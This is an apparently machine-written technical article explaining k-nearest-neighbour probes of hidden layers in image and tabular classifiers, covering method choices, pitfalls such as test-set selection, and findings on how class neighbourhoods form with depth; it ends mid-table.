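# Nearest-neighbour probes of hidden layers, and when a middle layer classifies better than the whole network

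## Layers, representations and nearest-neighbour voting

A nearest-neighbour probe is a tool for examining the intermediate results of a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into birds, cats and ships. The network processes an input in a series of steps called layers, and its user normally sees only the result of the last one. The probe takes the result at an earlier layer, finds the training examples with the most similar results at that layer, and predicts the most common class among them. Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of predictions for a single input, which shows how the classification changes on the way to the network's final answer.

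*DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) compared networks with nearest-neighbour classifiers at various layers. More recently, *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) built the technique into a visual tool for studying which inputs are hard to classify. The result that draws the most attention is from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021). On 100 selected photographs, a probe at a middle layer was right 98% of the time, and the complete network 25%. How the researchers chose the photographs and the layer determines how useful such a gap is to someone who does not already have the right answers.

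### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, aeroplanes, cats and ships. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, so a computer stores it as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A small network might classify these photographs in four layers. The first two are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. The last two are fully connected layers, in which every output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. Between layers, the network applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without it, each output of the whole network would be just a weighted sum of the original inputs.

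Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, which is that layer's representation of the input image. The image itself is written x, and its representations are written h₁ for the first layer, h₂ for the second, and so on. A list of 500 numbers is also a point in a 500-dimensional space, so each image has a point at every layer, and we can find which other images are near it at that layer.

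The last layer outputs ten scores, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three classes. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18 after the first step, and 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00 after the division. This softmax output is the final classifier, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

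The weights start random. Training changes them in small steps so that the softmax output puts more probability on the correct label of each training image. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the correct class in the lecture's example has probability 0.13, the loss is 2.04. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

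CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network can fit its training images much better than it classifies new ones, so only accuracy on images outside the training set indicates how well it will work in use. Developers usually hold back some of the training images as a validation set, use it to choose between settings, and run the test set once at the end. Li and colleagues warn that choosing settings on the test set leaves no idea of how the method will perform on new data. Trying a probe at every layer and reporting the one with the best test score also uses the test labels to choose a setting.

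### Classifying by nearest neighbours

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, in 1951. Its only training step is to store the training examples with their labels. To classify a new input, it computes the distance to every stored example and predicts the most common label among the k closest.

Distance usually means straight-line distance, also called L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in the two lists. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The two can rank neighbours differently. From (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally far away in L1, but in L2 the second is closer, at about 0.71 compared with 1.

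Suppose k is 5 and the new photograph shows a bird in flight. Its five nearest neighbours have the labels bird, aeroplane, bird, bird and aeroplane. The prediction is bird, with three votes out of five. Baldock and colleagues use this share of the votes as the probe's confidence, here 0.6. In general, the confidence in class c is

(number of the k nearest training examples with label c) / k.

A vote share of 0.6 may not mean a 60% chance of being right, and checking whether it does requires labelled images from outside the training set. Training images can't be used to judge the rule's accuracy either, at least when k is 1, because each one is its own nearest neighbour and the rule scores 100%.

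k-NN does badly on photographs when it compares raw pixels. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies are at the same pixel distance from the original, although a person would barely notice the one-pixel shift. In a photograph of a bird in flight, a large area of blue sky may affect the distance more than the bird does.

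A k-NN probe applies the same voting rule to a network's representations at one layer. The researcher passes every training image through the trained network and stores its representation at that layer, say h₂, with its label. To classify a new image, the researcher passes it through the same network and takes a vote among the k stored points nearest to its h₂. Using h₁ or h₃ instead gives a separate probe with its own prediction. The researcher chooses k, the distance measure and the exact places to probe.

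### Probes and the linear probe

More generally, a probe is a simple classifier fitted to the representations of one layer while the network stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method in language research and traces it to work on word representations in 2015. In that field, the probe and the network usually have different tasks. A network might judge whether a text is favourable while the probe predicts which words are nouns. With the image classifier, the probe and the network predict the same ten classes, so their accuracies can be compared directly.

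The linear probe for image networks comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer k they fit a classifier of the form

softmax(W hₖ + b),

where the weights W and the offsets b belong to the probe alone. Fitting them sends no correction back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The form also has a technical advantage: fitting it is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

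One of their test networks has the same layout as the small classifier above, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, but its inputs are handwritten digits. They probed it before training, when its weights were random, and the probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Random transformations can make classes easier to separate, so a good probe score is weak evidence that training organised the class information. Several studies in Belinkov's review use a fairer baseline, which is the same probe on a randomised copy of the network.

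A linear probe tests whether flat boundaries can separate the classes at a layer, while a k-NN probe, which has no weights to learn, tests whether images of the same class lie close together. According to Baldock and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found similar accuracies for the two. Neither probe shows that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that the researcher fits the probe separately from the network, and that its success establishes only a correlation between representation and label. If a probe at h₂ predicts "bird", that label can be recovered from h₂, but the later layers may or may not use the information that makes this possible.

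### Information and ease of reading

It may seem odd that an unfinished result could be better than the finished one. Information theory gives a reason to expect at least that it contains no less. The mutual information between the class Y and the image X is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the image and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is about 3.3 bits, and no representation can contain more than that about the class.

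The data-processing inequality states that processing cannot increase mutual information. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write it for the layers of a network. For any layer i that comes after layer j,

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; hⱼ) ≥ I(Y; hᵢ) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ),

where Ŷ is the network's prediction. The reason is simple. Anyone who has hⱼ can compute hᵢ by running the remaining layers, so every guess that hᵢ allows is also available from hⱼ. Once a layer has lost information about the class, no later layer can recover it. The quantities stay equal only if each layer keeps everything in its input that bears on the class.

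This assumes that each layer receives input only from the layer before it. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Alain and Bengio built an extreme case with 128 layers and one connection that skips the first half. They probed the bypassed layers and found no useful signal passing through them, but the network still learned to classify digits. Its later layers contain more information about the class than the bypassed ones because they receive it through the skip connection. In networks with short skip connections, the inequality does hold between the points where the skip connections have rejoined the main path.

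If information can only fall, probes ought to do worse with depth, and in general they do better. Alain and Bengio resolve the apparent contradiction with a picture of a lion next to a printout of the raw contents of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture lets a person see the lion in time to run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the idea exact. They fix a set V of permitted predictors and define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when given X. Usable information is then

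I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

with ∅ standing for no input at all. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can raise it. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) prefers to say that processing makes existing information more usable, which leaves the inequality intact.

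For a linear probe, V is the set of linear classifiers. A k-NN probe fits the definition more loosely, because fixing k and the stored examples leaves only one predictor and nothing to optimise. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) fits this case more closely, relating the error of k-NN on transformed inputs to two properties of the transformation. "Safety" is how far the transformation lowers the best accuracy any classifier could reach, and "smoothness" concerns how hard it is to recover the class probabilities from the new representation. Adding layers cannot raise the best possible accuracy and may lower it, but it can make the class much easier to recover.

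*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) draws a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that probing should estimate mutual information, so the best probe is always the most accurate one, however complex. It also shows that if a language model never gives two sentences the same representation, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. On this view, probing reveals little about a network until someone defines "ease of extraction". *Conditional probing* (2021) starts from the same inequality but concludes that mutual information was the wrong target, since a representation is more useful when the network has already done some of the processing. The second position is more helpful for comparing layers, because an unlimited probe would score the same at every layer that keeps its inputs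 distinct.

A middle layer can therefore classify better than the output. Later layers may discard details that distinguish the bird from an aeroplane, or they may keep those details but still move the bird's point in among the aeroplanes. Neither is usual, because training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes separable. Alain and Bengio describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

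### Three comparisons

Claims that a middle layer classifies better than the whole network rest on different comparisons, which can give very different results even for the same network.

One comparison sets a middle-layer probe against the network's final classifier, as in the result of 98% against 25%. This resembles a choice a user could make in practice, since they could use the probe's answer instead of the network's. But the comparison changes both the layer and the type of classifier, so either could cause a gap. Baldock and colleagues also picked the 100 photographs by a procedure that depends on their labels, so 98% is not the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

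Over a whole test set, a middle layer usually classifies only slightly better than the whole network, or does worse. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) added six internal classifiers to each of four networks without changing the original weights. Each internal classifier is a small trained classifier that makes a prediction from one hidden layer. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best internal classifier in the VGG-16 network was right on 59.3% of test images, compared with 58.6% for the final classifier. In the other three networks, the best internal classifier was 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the final one.

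To find out whether the later layers have made the representation worse, a researcher has to compare the same probe at a middle layer and at the last layer. Alain and Bengio did this with linear probes on ResNet-50, a much deeper image network, where the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last probed layer. This average can still hide individual images that later layers represent less well. On the 100 photographs from Baldock and colleagues, the k-NN probes favour the true class in early layers and a wrong one in later layers, so the switch from voting to softmax cannot fully explain the gap.

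The largest figures come from counting an image as correct if at least one layer classifies it correctly. By this count, Kaya and colleagues obtain 75% for the same VGG-16, 16 points above the final classifier's accuracy. Much of such a gain can arise even if no layer is better than another. Two classifiers that are each right on 59% of images, and whose errors are independent, give at least one right answer on 83% of them. The 16 points are an oracle gain, which means they come from using the true label to choose the best layer for each image. They are therefore an upper bound on the gain from any method of choosing among those classifiers. Kaya and colleagues call the underlying assumption impractical because it requires a perfect way of telling wrong classifications from correct ones.

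## Building a nearest-neighbour probe at each layer

To compare layers, a researcher builds a k-NN probe at each one in five steps.

1. Choose where to probe. Baldock and colleagues use the input itself, a series of hidden layers and the softmax output.
2. Pass every training image through the network once. Store its representation at each chosen layer, together with its label. The stored set for one layer is that layer's bank.
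3. Pass the new image through the same network and record its representation at the same layers.
4. At one layer, find the k nearest representations in the bank and count their labels. The most common label is the prediction, and its share of the votes is the confidence.
5. Repeat step 4 at each of the other layers, using that layer's own bank.

These steps make no use of the new image's label, so a user could run them on an image that nobody has labelled.

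Suppose the small four-layer classifier receives a photograph of a bird in flight, and k is 10. The votes at its three hidden layers might be as follows.

| Layer | Bird | Aeroplane | Ship | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 5 | 2 | aeroplane | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 6 | 4 | 0 | bird | 0.6 |
| h₃ | 2 | 8 | 0 | aeroplane | 0.8 |

The ten neighbours can be different photographs at each layer. They may mostly share the blue background at h₁ and the outline of the wings at h₂. If the softmax output is also "aeroplane", the probe at h₂ is right where the network is wrong. A user without the label sees only the sequence aeroplane, bird, aeroplane, and the most confident vote, at h₃, is wrong. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every k-NN probe agrees with the network's final answer, so here it is h₃. Two classes can also tie, so the researcher needs a fixed rule,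 such as taking the label of the nearest neighbour.

### The number of neighbours

With a small k, one odd or mislabelled training image can decide the vote. Suppose 40% of the training labels are random draws from the ten classes, and a new bird photograph lands in a group of training images that all show birds. Each neighbour then has the label "bird" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so a probe with k = 1 is right 64% of the time. With k = 30, "bird" gets about 19 votes on average and every other class about one, so the probe is almost always right. But if k is larger than the group, the remaining votes come from less similar images.

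Baldock and colleagues tried k = 3, 10 and 30 after every operation of VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. Changing k affected accuracy about as much as training the network from different random starting weights. They used k = 30 in all their probes. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues set k to a tenth of the number of images per class, which also came to 30, and their findings held over a wide range of values. Both results are averages over many images, so the prediction for a single image with a close vote may still change between k = 10 and k = 30.

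Some studies give closer neighbours more weight. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) weights each neighbour's vote by exp(s / 0.07), where s is its cosine similarity to the new image. Cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when two representations point in the same direction. A neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about 17 times as much as one with 0.7, so a few images can decide the result even when 100 neighbours vote.

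Researchers often tune k as well. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* reports the best validation accuracy among k = 10, 20 and 100. *Masked Swingers* (2026) starts from a grid of 144 combinations of k and the weighting constant, and selects the best using the evaluation images. This makes the scores slightly optimistic, but the comparison between models stays fairly even because the tuning is the same for each. Tuning k separately for each layer on the test images would further inflate the best layer's score, which is already inflated when that layer is chosen using test labels. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) avoids tuning on the test images by building its bank from 80% of the labelled training images and keeping the other 20% for validation.

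### Distance and scale

Most studies use either Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance, or cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity ignores length. Compared with the point (1, 2), the point (3, 6) has similarity 1 and the point (2, 1) has similarity 0.8, so (3, 6) is the closer neighbour. In Euclidean distance (2, 1) is much closer, at 1.4 against 4.5.

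The choice between them is really a choice about length. If the researcher first scales every representation to length 1, then

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

and both measures rank the neighbours identically, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) points out. In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021), which uses such scaled representations, k-NN identified bird species with 63.67% accuracy using squared Euclidean distance and 63.33% using cosine similarity. The small gap comes with a different weighting constant for each measure.

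Without scaling, a vector's length can matter a great deal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses distances to neighbours to detect inputs unlike the training data, and scaling vectors to length 1 improved its main error rate by 61%. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) found larger gains with cosine similarity than with Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It attributes the difference to having only 50,000 training images in a space of at least 512 dimensions, and uses Euclidean distance for ImageNet, which is much larger.

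Neither measure helps when a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of coordinates dominate cosine similarity in transformer language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest values reach about 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B but stay below about 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models whose middle layers contain such large values, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variation in those layers. A k-NN probe at one of these layers therefore compares inputs on little more than one or two numbers. Its accuracy could drop and then recover at later layers even if the layers all held the same information about the class.

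The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Some theory favours an even spread. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) studies a neighbour rule that averages over all stored points within a fixed radius. It proves that, for a given total variance, the rule's bias is smallest when the representations follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. It also shows that uneven spread makes linear probes less accurate. This theory covers unknown future tasks, however. For one particular task, standardising can enlarge coordinates that contain mostly noise, so it is worth checking whether it changes the ranking of layers.

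### Pooling and the position of the probe

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its filters. The first layer of VGG16 applies 64 filters at 32 × 32 positions to a CIFAR-10 image, which gives 65,536 numbers. Comparing all of them makes position matter, so a bird on the left of one photograph may be far from a similar bird on the right of another. One form of pooling averages each filter's grid, leaving 64 numbers that record how strongly each pattern occurs but not where.

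Probing a vision transformer also requires choosing how to represent the image as a single vector. The model cuts an image into patches and processes a vector, or token, for each patch, usually with one extra token, called CLS, that collects information about the whole image. In *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025), k-NN accuracy was 70.0% with the CLS token and 67.8% with the average of the patch tokens.

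That ranking can change with depth. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted linear probes at each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, and the CLS token scored worse than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers but better in the last ones. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) used validation data to pick the best layer for the CLS token and for the average of all tokens. The average was more accurate, and its best layer came earlier. A probe on the CLS token alone could therefore make the middle layers look worse than they are. Both studies used linear classifiers, so the effect may differ in size for k-NN probes.

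A probe's exact position within a layer also affects its accuracy. Many networks follow each weighted sum with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Baldock and colleagues placed probes after every operation and found that accuracy alternated between two levels, higher just before each ReLU and lower just after it. The ReLU probably lowers accuracy by making some different points identical. For example, both (−3, 1) and (−0.1, 1) become (0, 1). If a researcher probed one layer before the ReLU and the next one after it, the second layer would look worse for a reason unrelated to depth.

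For their main measurements, Baldock and colleagues therefore probed VGG16 after each convolution and before the ReLU. In ResNet18, a network with skip connections, they probed at the end of each block, after the skipped signal had rejoined the main path, so that the probe received the same input as the next block.

### When a training image is in its own bank

Researchers also run probes on training images, for instance to find mislabelled ones. Each image is then its own nearest neighbour, so a mislabelled image always gets at least one vote for its wrong label. The image's own vote is one of 30 when k is 30, but one of three when k is 3.

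The solution is to find k + 1 neighbours and drop the image itself. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares neighbourhoods across the layers of language models, defines its neighbour sets this way. But training has already fitted the network's weights to the image's label, so probe accuracy on training images is still a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

Near-copies can cause a similar problem for test images. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes test photographs that people found hard to recognise but that the network classified correctly and with too much confidence. Their neighbours in the early layers included very similar training photographs.

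### Distances in many dimensions

Representations often have thousands of coordinates, and distances between random points in such spaces are nearly all the same. If the d coordinates are independent, a squared distance is the sum of d independent terms, so its average grows in proportion to d but its spread grows only in proportion to √d. For normally distributed coordinates, distances vary by about 23% around their average in 10 dimensions and by about 0.7% in 10,000. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) tracks the gap between the nearest and farthest neighbours and warns that small disturbances can change which neighbours a search returns once that gap has nearly closed.

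However, a vote depends only on the order of the distances, and a small gap can still be reliable. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases in which the relative gap shrinks to zero but a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably the correct one. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that distances even out more slowly when coordinates depend on one another, as they do in real data. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) notes that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

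A more specific problem for probes is hubs, which are points that appear among the neighbours of a very large share of the others. Doimo and colleagues examined 90,000 ImageNet photographs in the 152-layer network ResNet152. With 30 neighbours per photograph, an average photograph appears in 30 neighbourhoods. At layer 34, one photograph appeared in 75,663. The hubs were mostly simple images, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. Their labels count in the vote for almost any new image, so a low k-NN score at such a layer may partly reflect hubs and not a lack of information about the class. Counting how often each training image appears as a neighbour would reveal the hubs.

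*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) searches only the last hidden layer. Its reasons are that earlier layers have very many dimensions, so searching them takes a lot of computation, and that similarity there may have little to do with meaning. A layer-by-layer probe can test the second reason, but it still requires the extra computation.

### Memory and search

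The 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 produce about 276,000 numbers for one CIFAR-10 image. At four bytes per number, the banks for 50,000 training images take about 55 gigabytes. An exact search compares the new image with every stored one, which takes about 14 billion multiplications across all the layers. Classifying the image with the network takes only about 0.3 billion.

For a one-off study, memory is the main obstacle. A graphics processor that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second could find the neighbours of all 10,000 test images in about 14 seconds, not counting data transfer. Search time matters more in regular use, for example in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which looks up neighbours at many layers for each new input.

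Averaging over positions reduces the 276,000 numbers to about 4,200. The banks then fit into less than one gigabyte, and the search takes about 0.2 billion multiplications. Larger training sets need more memory and computation. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) searches all 1.28 million ImageNet training images with 512 numbers each. For a single layer, this takes 2.6 gigabytes of memory and about 0.7 billion multiplications per new image.

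*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* takes two other shortcuts to keep its visual tool responsive. It searches for approximate neighbours, which is faster but can miss some of the true ones. It also compresses hidden layers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the representations vary most, though these may not be the directions that distinguish the classes. Subspace probes, which researchers use on networks trained with wrong labels, deliberately restrict the representation to selected directions.

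### Nearest neighbours or logistic regression

Baldock and colleagues considered using logistic regression, the standard linear probe, instead of k-NN, and compared the two on VGG16 and CIFAR-10. Logistic regression separated the training images completely after the first convolution, so its accuracy on them could not reveal at which later layer the classes form clusters. The k-NN probes had lower accuracy until the classes were fully clustered, which is why the researchers chose them.

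Such early separation is not very surprising, because with 65,536 coordinates and at most 50,000 training images, a linear classifier can usually separate any labelling, even a random one. Baldock and colleagues also fitted logistic regression on a random half of the images and tested it on the other half, which is more informative because the classifier cannot fit the images it is tested on.

Even without this problem, the two probes can give opposite results. If birds lie at (0, 0.1), (1, 0.1) and so on, and aeroplanes lie directly below them at (0, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and so on, a horizontal line separates the classes perfectly. But each point's nearest neighbour is in the other class, 0.2 away, while the nearest point in its own class is 1 away. A k-NN probe with k = 1 that leaves out the point itself therefore misclassifies every point. Conversely, if birds form two tight clusters at opposite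 corners of a square and aeroplanes form clusters at the other two, k-NN is always right, but no single line can separate the classes.

The difference mostly disappears in the last hidden layer of a well-trained network. Cohen and colleagues took the representations just before the final fully connected layer in a large residual network, the small convolutional network LeNet and a network with a single hidden layer. They fitted k-NN with k = 30, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three classifiers had about the same test accuracy as the network. They also mostly gave the same answers on individual images, with agreement close to 100% in the deepest network.

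The network no longer resembled k-NN when it overfitted, that is, fitted its training images but did badly on new ones. Logistic regression and the support vector machine still behaved much like the network. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), which builds on this work, also reports a qualitative difference between neural networks and k-NN. Matching accuracies at the end of a good network are therefore weak evidence that the probes are interchangeable in earlier layers or in networks trained on wrong labels.

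### The same probe at the last layer

When a k-NN probe at a middle layer beats the network, the gain has two parts:

middle k-NN − network = (middle k-NN − last-layer k-NN) + (last-layer k-NN − network).

The first bracket is the effect of changing the layer, and the second is the effect of voting. Calculating either requires a last-layer probe with the same k, distance measure and pooling as the middle-layer probe.

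Neighbour voting can produce a small gain even without an earlier layer. The network in *iStructTab* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) classifies skin lesions into seven types from photographs and patient data. Its softmax output was right on 85.17% of 2,003 test cases, and a k-NN probe with k = 20 on its final representation was right on 85.7%. The gain is about 11 cases, which could easily be chance. The neighbours also appear to have been other test cases, whose labels a user would not have.

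With k = 1, the same probe scored only 79.1% at the last layer. If a middle layer had scored 82% with k = 1, it would have been 3 points worse than the network but 3 points better than the last layer under the same probe. Without the last-layer score, a researcher would conclude that the middle layer's representation was worse, when it was better suited to this probe.

The network and the nearest-neighbour probe can disagree often, even at the last layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared the network's prediction with the label of the nearest training image by cosine distance, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. On handwritten digits, the two agreed on 96.2% of images at the first layer and 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10, agreement rose from 32.8% to 88.1%, so the probe still gave a different answer for about one image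 in eight at the last layer. Some of these answers will be right where the network is wrong, and a study without the last-layer control could credit them to an earlier layer.

Baldock and colleagues found that the probe agreed with the network much more closely when they placed it after the softmax and used 30 neighbours. In most of their networks, the probe matched the final answer on every image, and in the rest it differed on fewer than one in 10,000. After the softmax, most training images have nearly all their probability on one class, so when the network classifies a new image as a bird, nearly all of the neighbouring training images are labelled "bird".

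On the 100 selected photographs, a k-NN probe after the softmax would therefore do about as badly as the network, so the middle layer's advantage comes almost entirely from the change of layer. To find out how much of the damage occurs in the hidden layers and how much in the last weighted sum and the softmax, the researcher would also need to probe the last hidden layer, as Cohen and colleagues did.

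## How class neighbourhoods form with depth

Running the same k-NN probe at every layer gives two curves. The accuracy curve shows the share of images for which the probe predicts the true class. The agreement curve shows the share for which it matches the network's prediction, right or wrong. Measuring agreement on new images doesn't require their true labels.

Together, the curves limit how often a probe can be right where the network is wrong. The two must disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so

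(share only the probe gets right) + (share only the network gets right) ≤ 1 − agreement.

The difference between these two shares is the difference between the two accuracies. It follows that

share only the probe gets right ≤ (1 − agreement − network accuracy + probe accuracy) / 2.

Suppose the network is right on 80% of images, a middle-layer probe is right on 76%, and the two give the same answer on 86%. The probe is then right and the network wrong on at most (0.14 − 0.04) / 2 = 5% of images. With only two classes, the figure is exactly 5%, because one of them must be right whenever they disagree.

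### Rises, jumps and falls

If accuracy rises gradually, each layer brings a few more images into neighbourhoods where their own class wins the vote. Individual images may still change suddenly. If each of 100 images switches from wrong to right at a single layer, and that layer varies from image to image, the average accuracy rises smoothly.

If accuracy jumps late in the network, most images move within a few layers into neighbourhoods where their own class wins the vote. The layers before the jump may still do necessary processing, such as removing differences in brightness, that has little effect on the vote.

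The meaning of a fall in accuracy depends on the agreement curve. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, later layers are moving images towards the wrong answers that the network will give, which can happen after training on wrong labels. A middle layer then classifies those images better than the whole network does. If both fall, distance has become a poor guide to the class at that layer, but the rest of the network may still classify well from the same representation.

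### A late jump on ImageNet

Doimo and colleagues followed neighbourhoods through ResNet152 with 300 training photographs from each of 300 ImageNet classes. They measured the neighbourhood overlap with the class labels, which for layer l is

χₗ = average over all images of (number of the k nearest neighbours with the image's own label) / k.

An overlap of 1 means that every neighbour has the right label. With 300 equally common classes, random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.003. Overlap is stricter than k-NN accuracy. An image with three neighbours of its own class out of 30 has an overlap of 0.1, but k-NN still classifies it correctly if no other class has more than two of the neighbours.

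The overlap was only 0.10 at layer 142 and rose to 0.72 over the few remaining layers. The increase was uneven across images. At layer 151, some photographs had almost no neighbours of their own class, while others had almost no neighbours from any other class.

Doimo and colleagues also counted how many neighbours an image keeps from one layer to the next. After a large reshuffle in the first layer, consecutive layers shared about 95% of their neighbours until layer 142. The overlap then dropped to 55% in a single step, and dropped again at layer 151, to 61%. Layer 142 shared almost no neighbours with the output, while layer 151 shared 35% and layer 152 shared 73%. Counting shared neighbours is a stricter test than measuring agreement between a probe and the network, since two layers can have entirely different neighbours with the same labels.

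To see which categories separate first, the researchers looked for density peaks, regions where the points lie closer together than in their surroundings. The method doesn't use the labels. It estimates the density around each point from the distances to its neighbours, then links each point to its nearest neighbour of higher density and follows these links to a peak. It merges two peaks if the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable.

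| Layer | How the photographs group |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large groups, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One group |
| 97 | Two large groups, mostly animals and mostly man-made objects |
| 142 | The same two groups, with 97% of the photographs |
| 145 | Smaller groups appear, such as spiders, cars and some dog breeds |
| 148 | Many more groups, some of them single classes such as piggy banks |
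| 152 | About one group per class |

The researchers compared these groups with the true categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Between layers 97 and 142, the index for animals against man-made objects rose to 0.22, while the index for the 300 classes stayed at about 0. After layer 142, the class index rose to 0.55 and the animal-object index fell back to 0. The index drops when one category splits into many groups, even if the network still separates the broad categories. At the last layer, the animal classes still lay mostly on one side and the objects on the other.

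Doimo and colleagues repeated the ResNet152 measurement on ten other networks from four families and found the same long flat stretch and late rise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) also plots these profiles for ten networks. All the photographs came from the training set, so the overlap for new photographs would probably be lower.

### When the rise is smoother

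How sharply the overlap jumps depends on the task. Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet152 on easier datasets. On handwritten digits, the overlap was already about 0.78 for the raw images and reached 1 by layer 34. On CIFAR-10, the flat stretch was shorter than on ImageNet and the rise was smoother. Doimo and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which takes more steps to separate. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so even random neighbours give an overlap of 0.1.

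How sudden the change looks also depends on the measure. Linear CKA, a common score for how similarly two layers arrange a whole set of inputs, rises steadily from the early layers of ResNet152 towards the output. It responds to large-scale structure, such as the separation of animals from objects, which develops well before the fine classes do. When Doimo and colleagues raised k to 300, the number of images in a class, the late jump in overlap also became hard to see. The jump is therefore a change in close neighbourhoods, so a smooth curve from another method does not contradict it.

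Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, found that difficulty had a similar effect in fully connected networks. They standardised each layer's coordinates and compared distances within classes to distances between classes, using a score that is 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for perfect separation. On handwritten digits, separation improved from the start. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, it began to improve quickly only after two layers, and on CIFAR-10 only after five. In these initial layers the classes sometimes became harder to tell apart. The rapid improvement then took about five layers on all three datasets.

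Schilling and colleagues also trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. Class separation followed the same layer-by-layer curve in all four, so the seventh layer of the 15-layer network separated the classes about as well as the last layer of the 7-layer network. If the networks had separated the classes mainly in their final layers, the deeper ones would have reached the same separation at later layers.

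### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models classify rows of a table, such as patient records. Given some labelled rows (context rows) and some unlabelled ones (query rows), the model predicts the labels of the query rows without changing its weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) probed three such models on 49 datasets, using the context rows as the bank.

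One of the models, TabICLv2, compresses each row into a single vector and then processes the vectors in 12 transformer blocks. The results below use k = 5 and Euclidean distance.

| Position | k-NN accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.772 | 0.817 |
| Block 1 | 0.824 | 0.885 |
| Block 5 | 0.835 | 0.897 |
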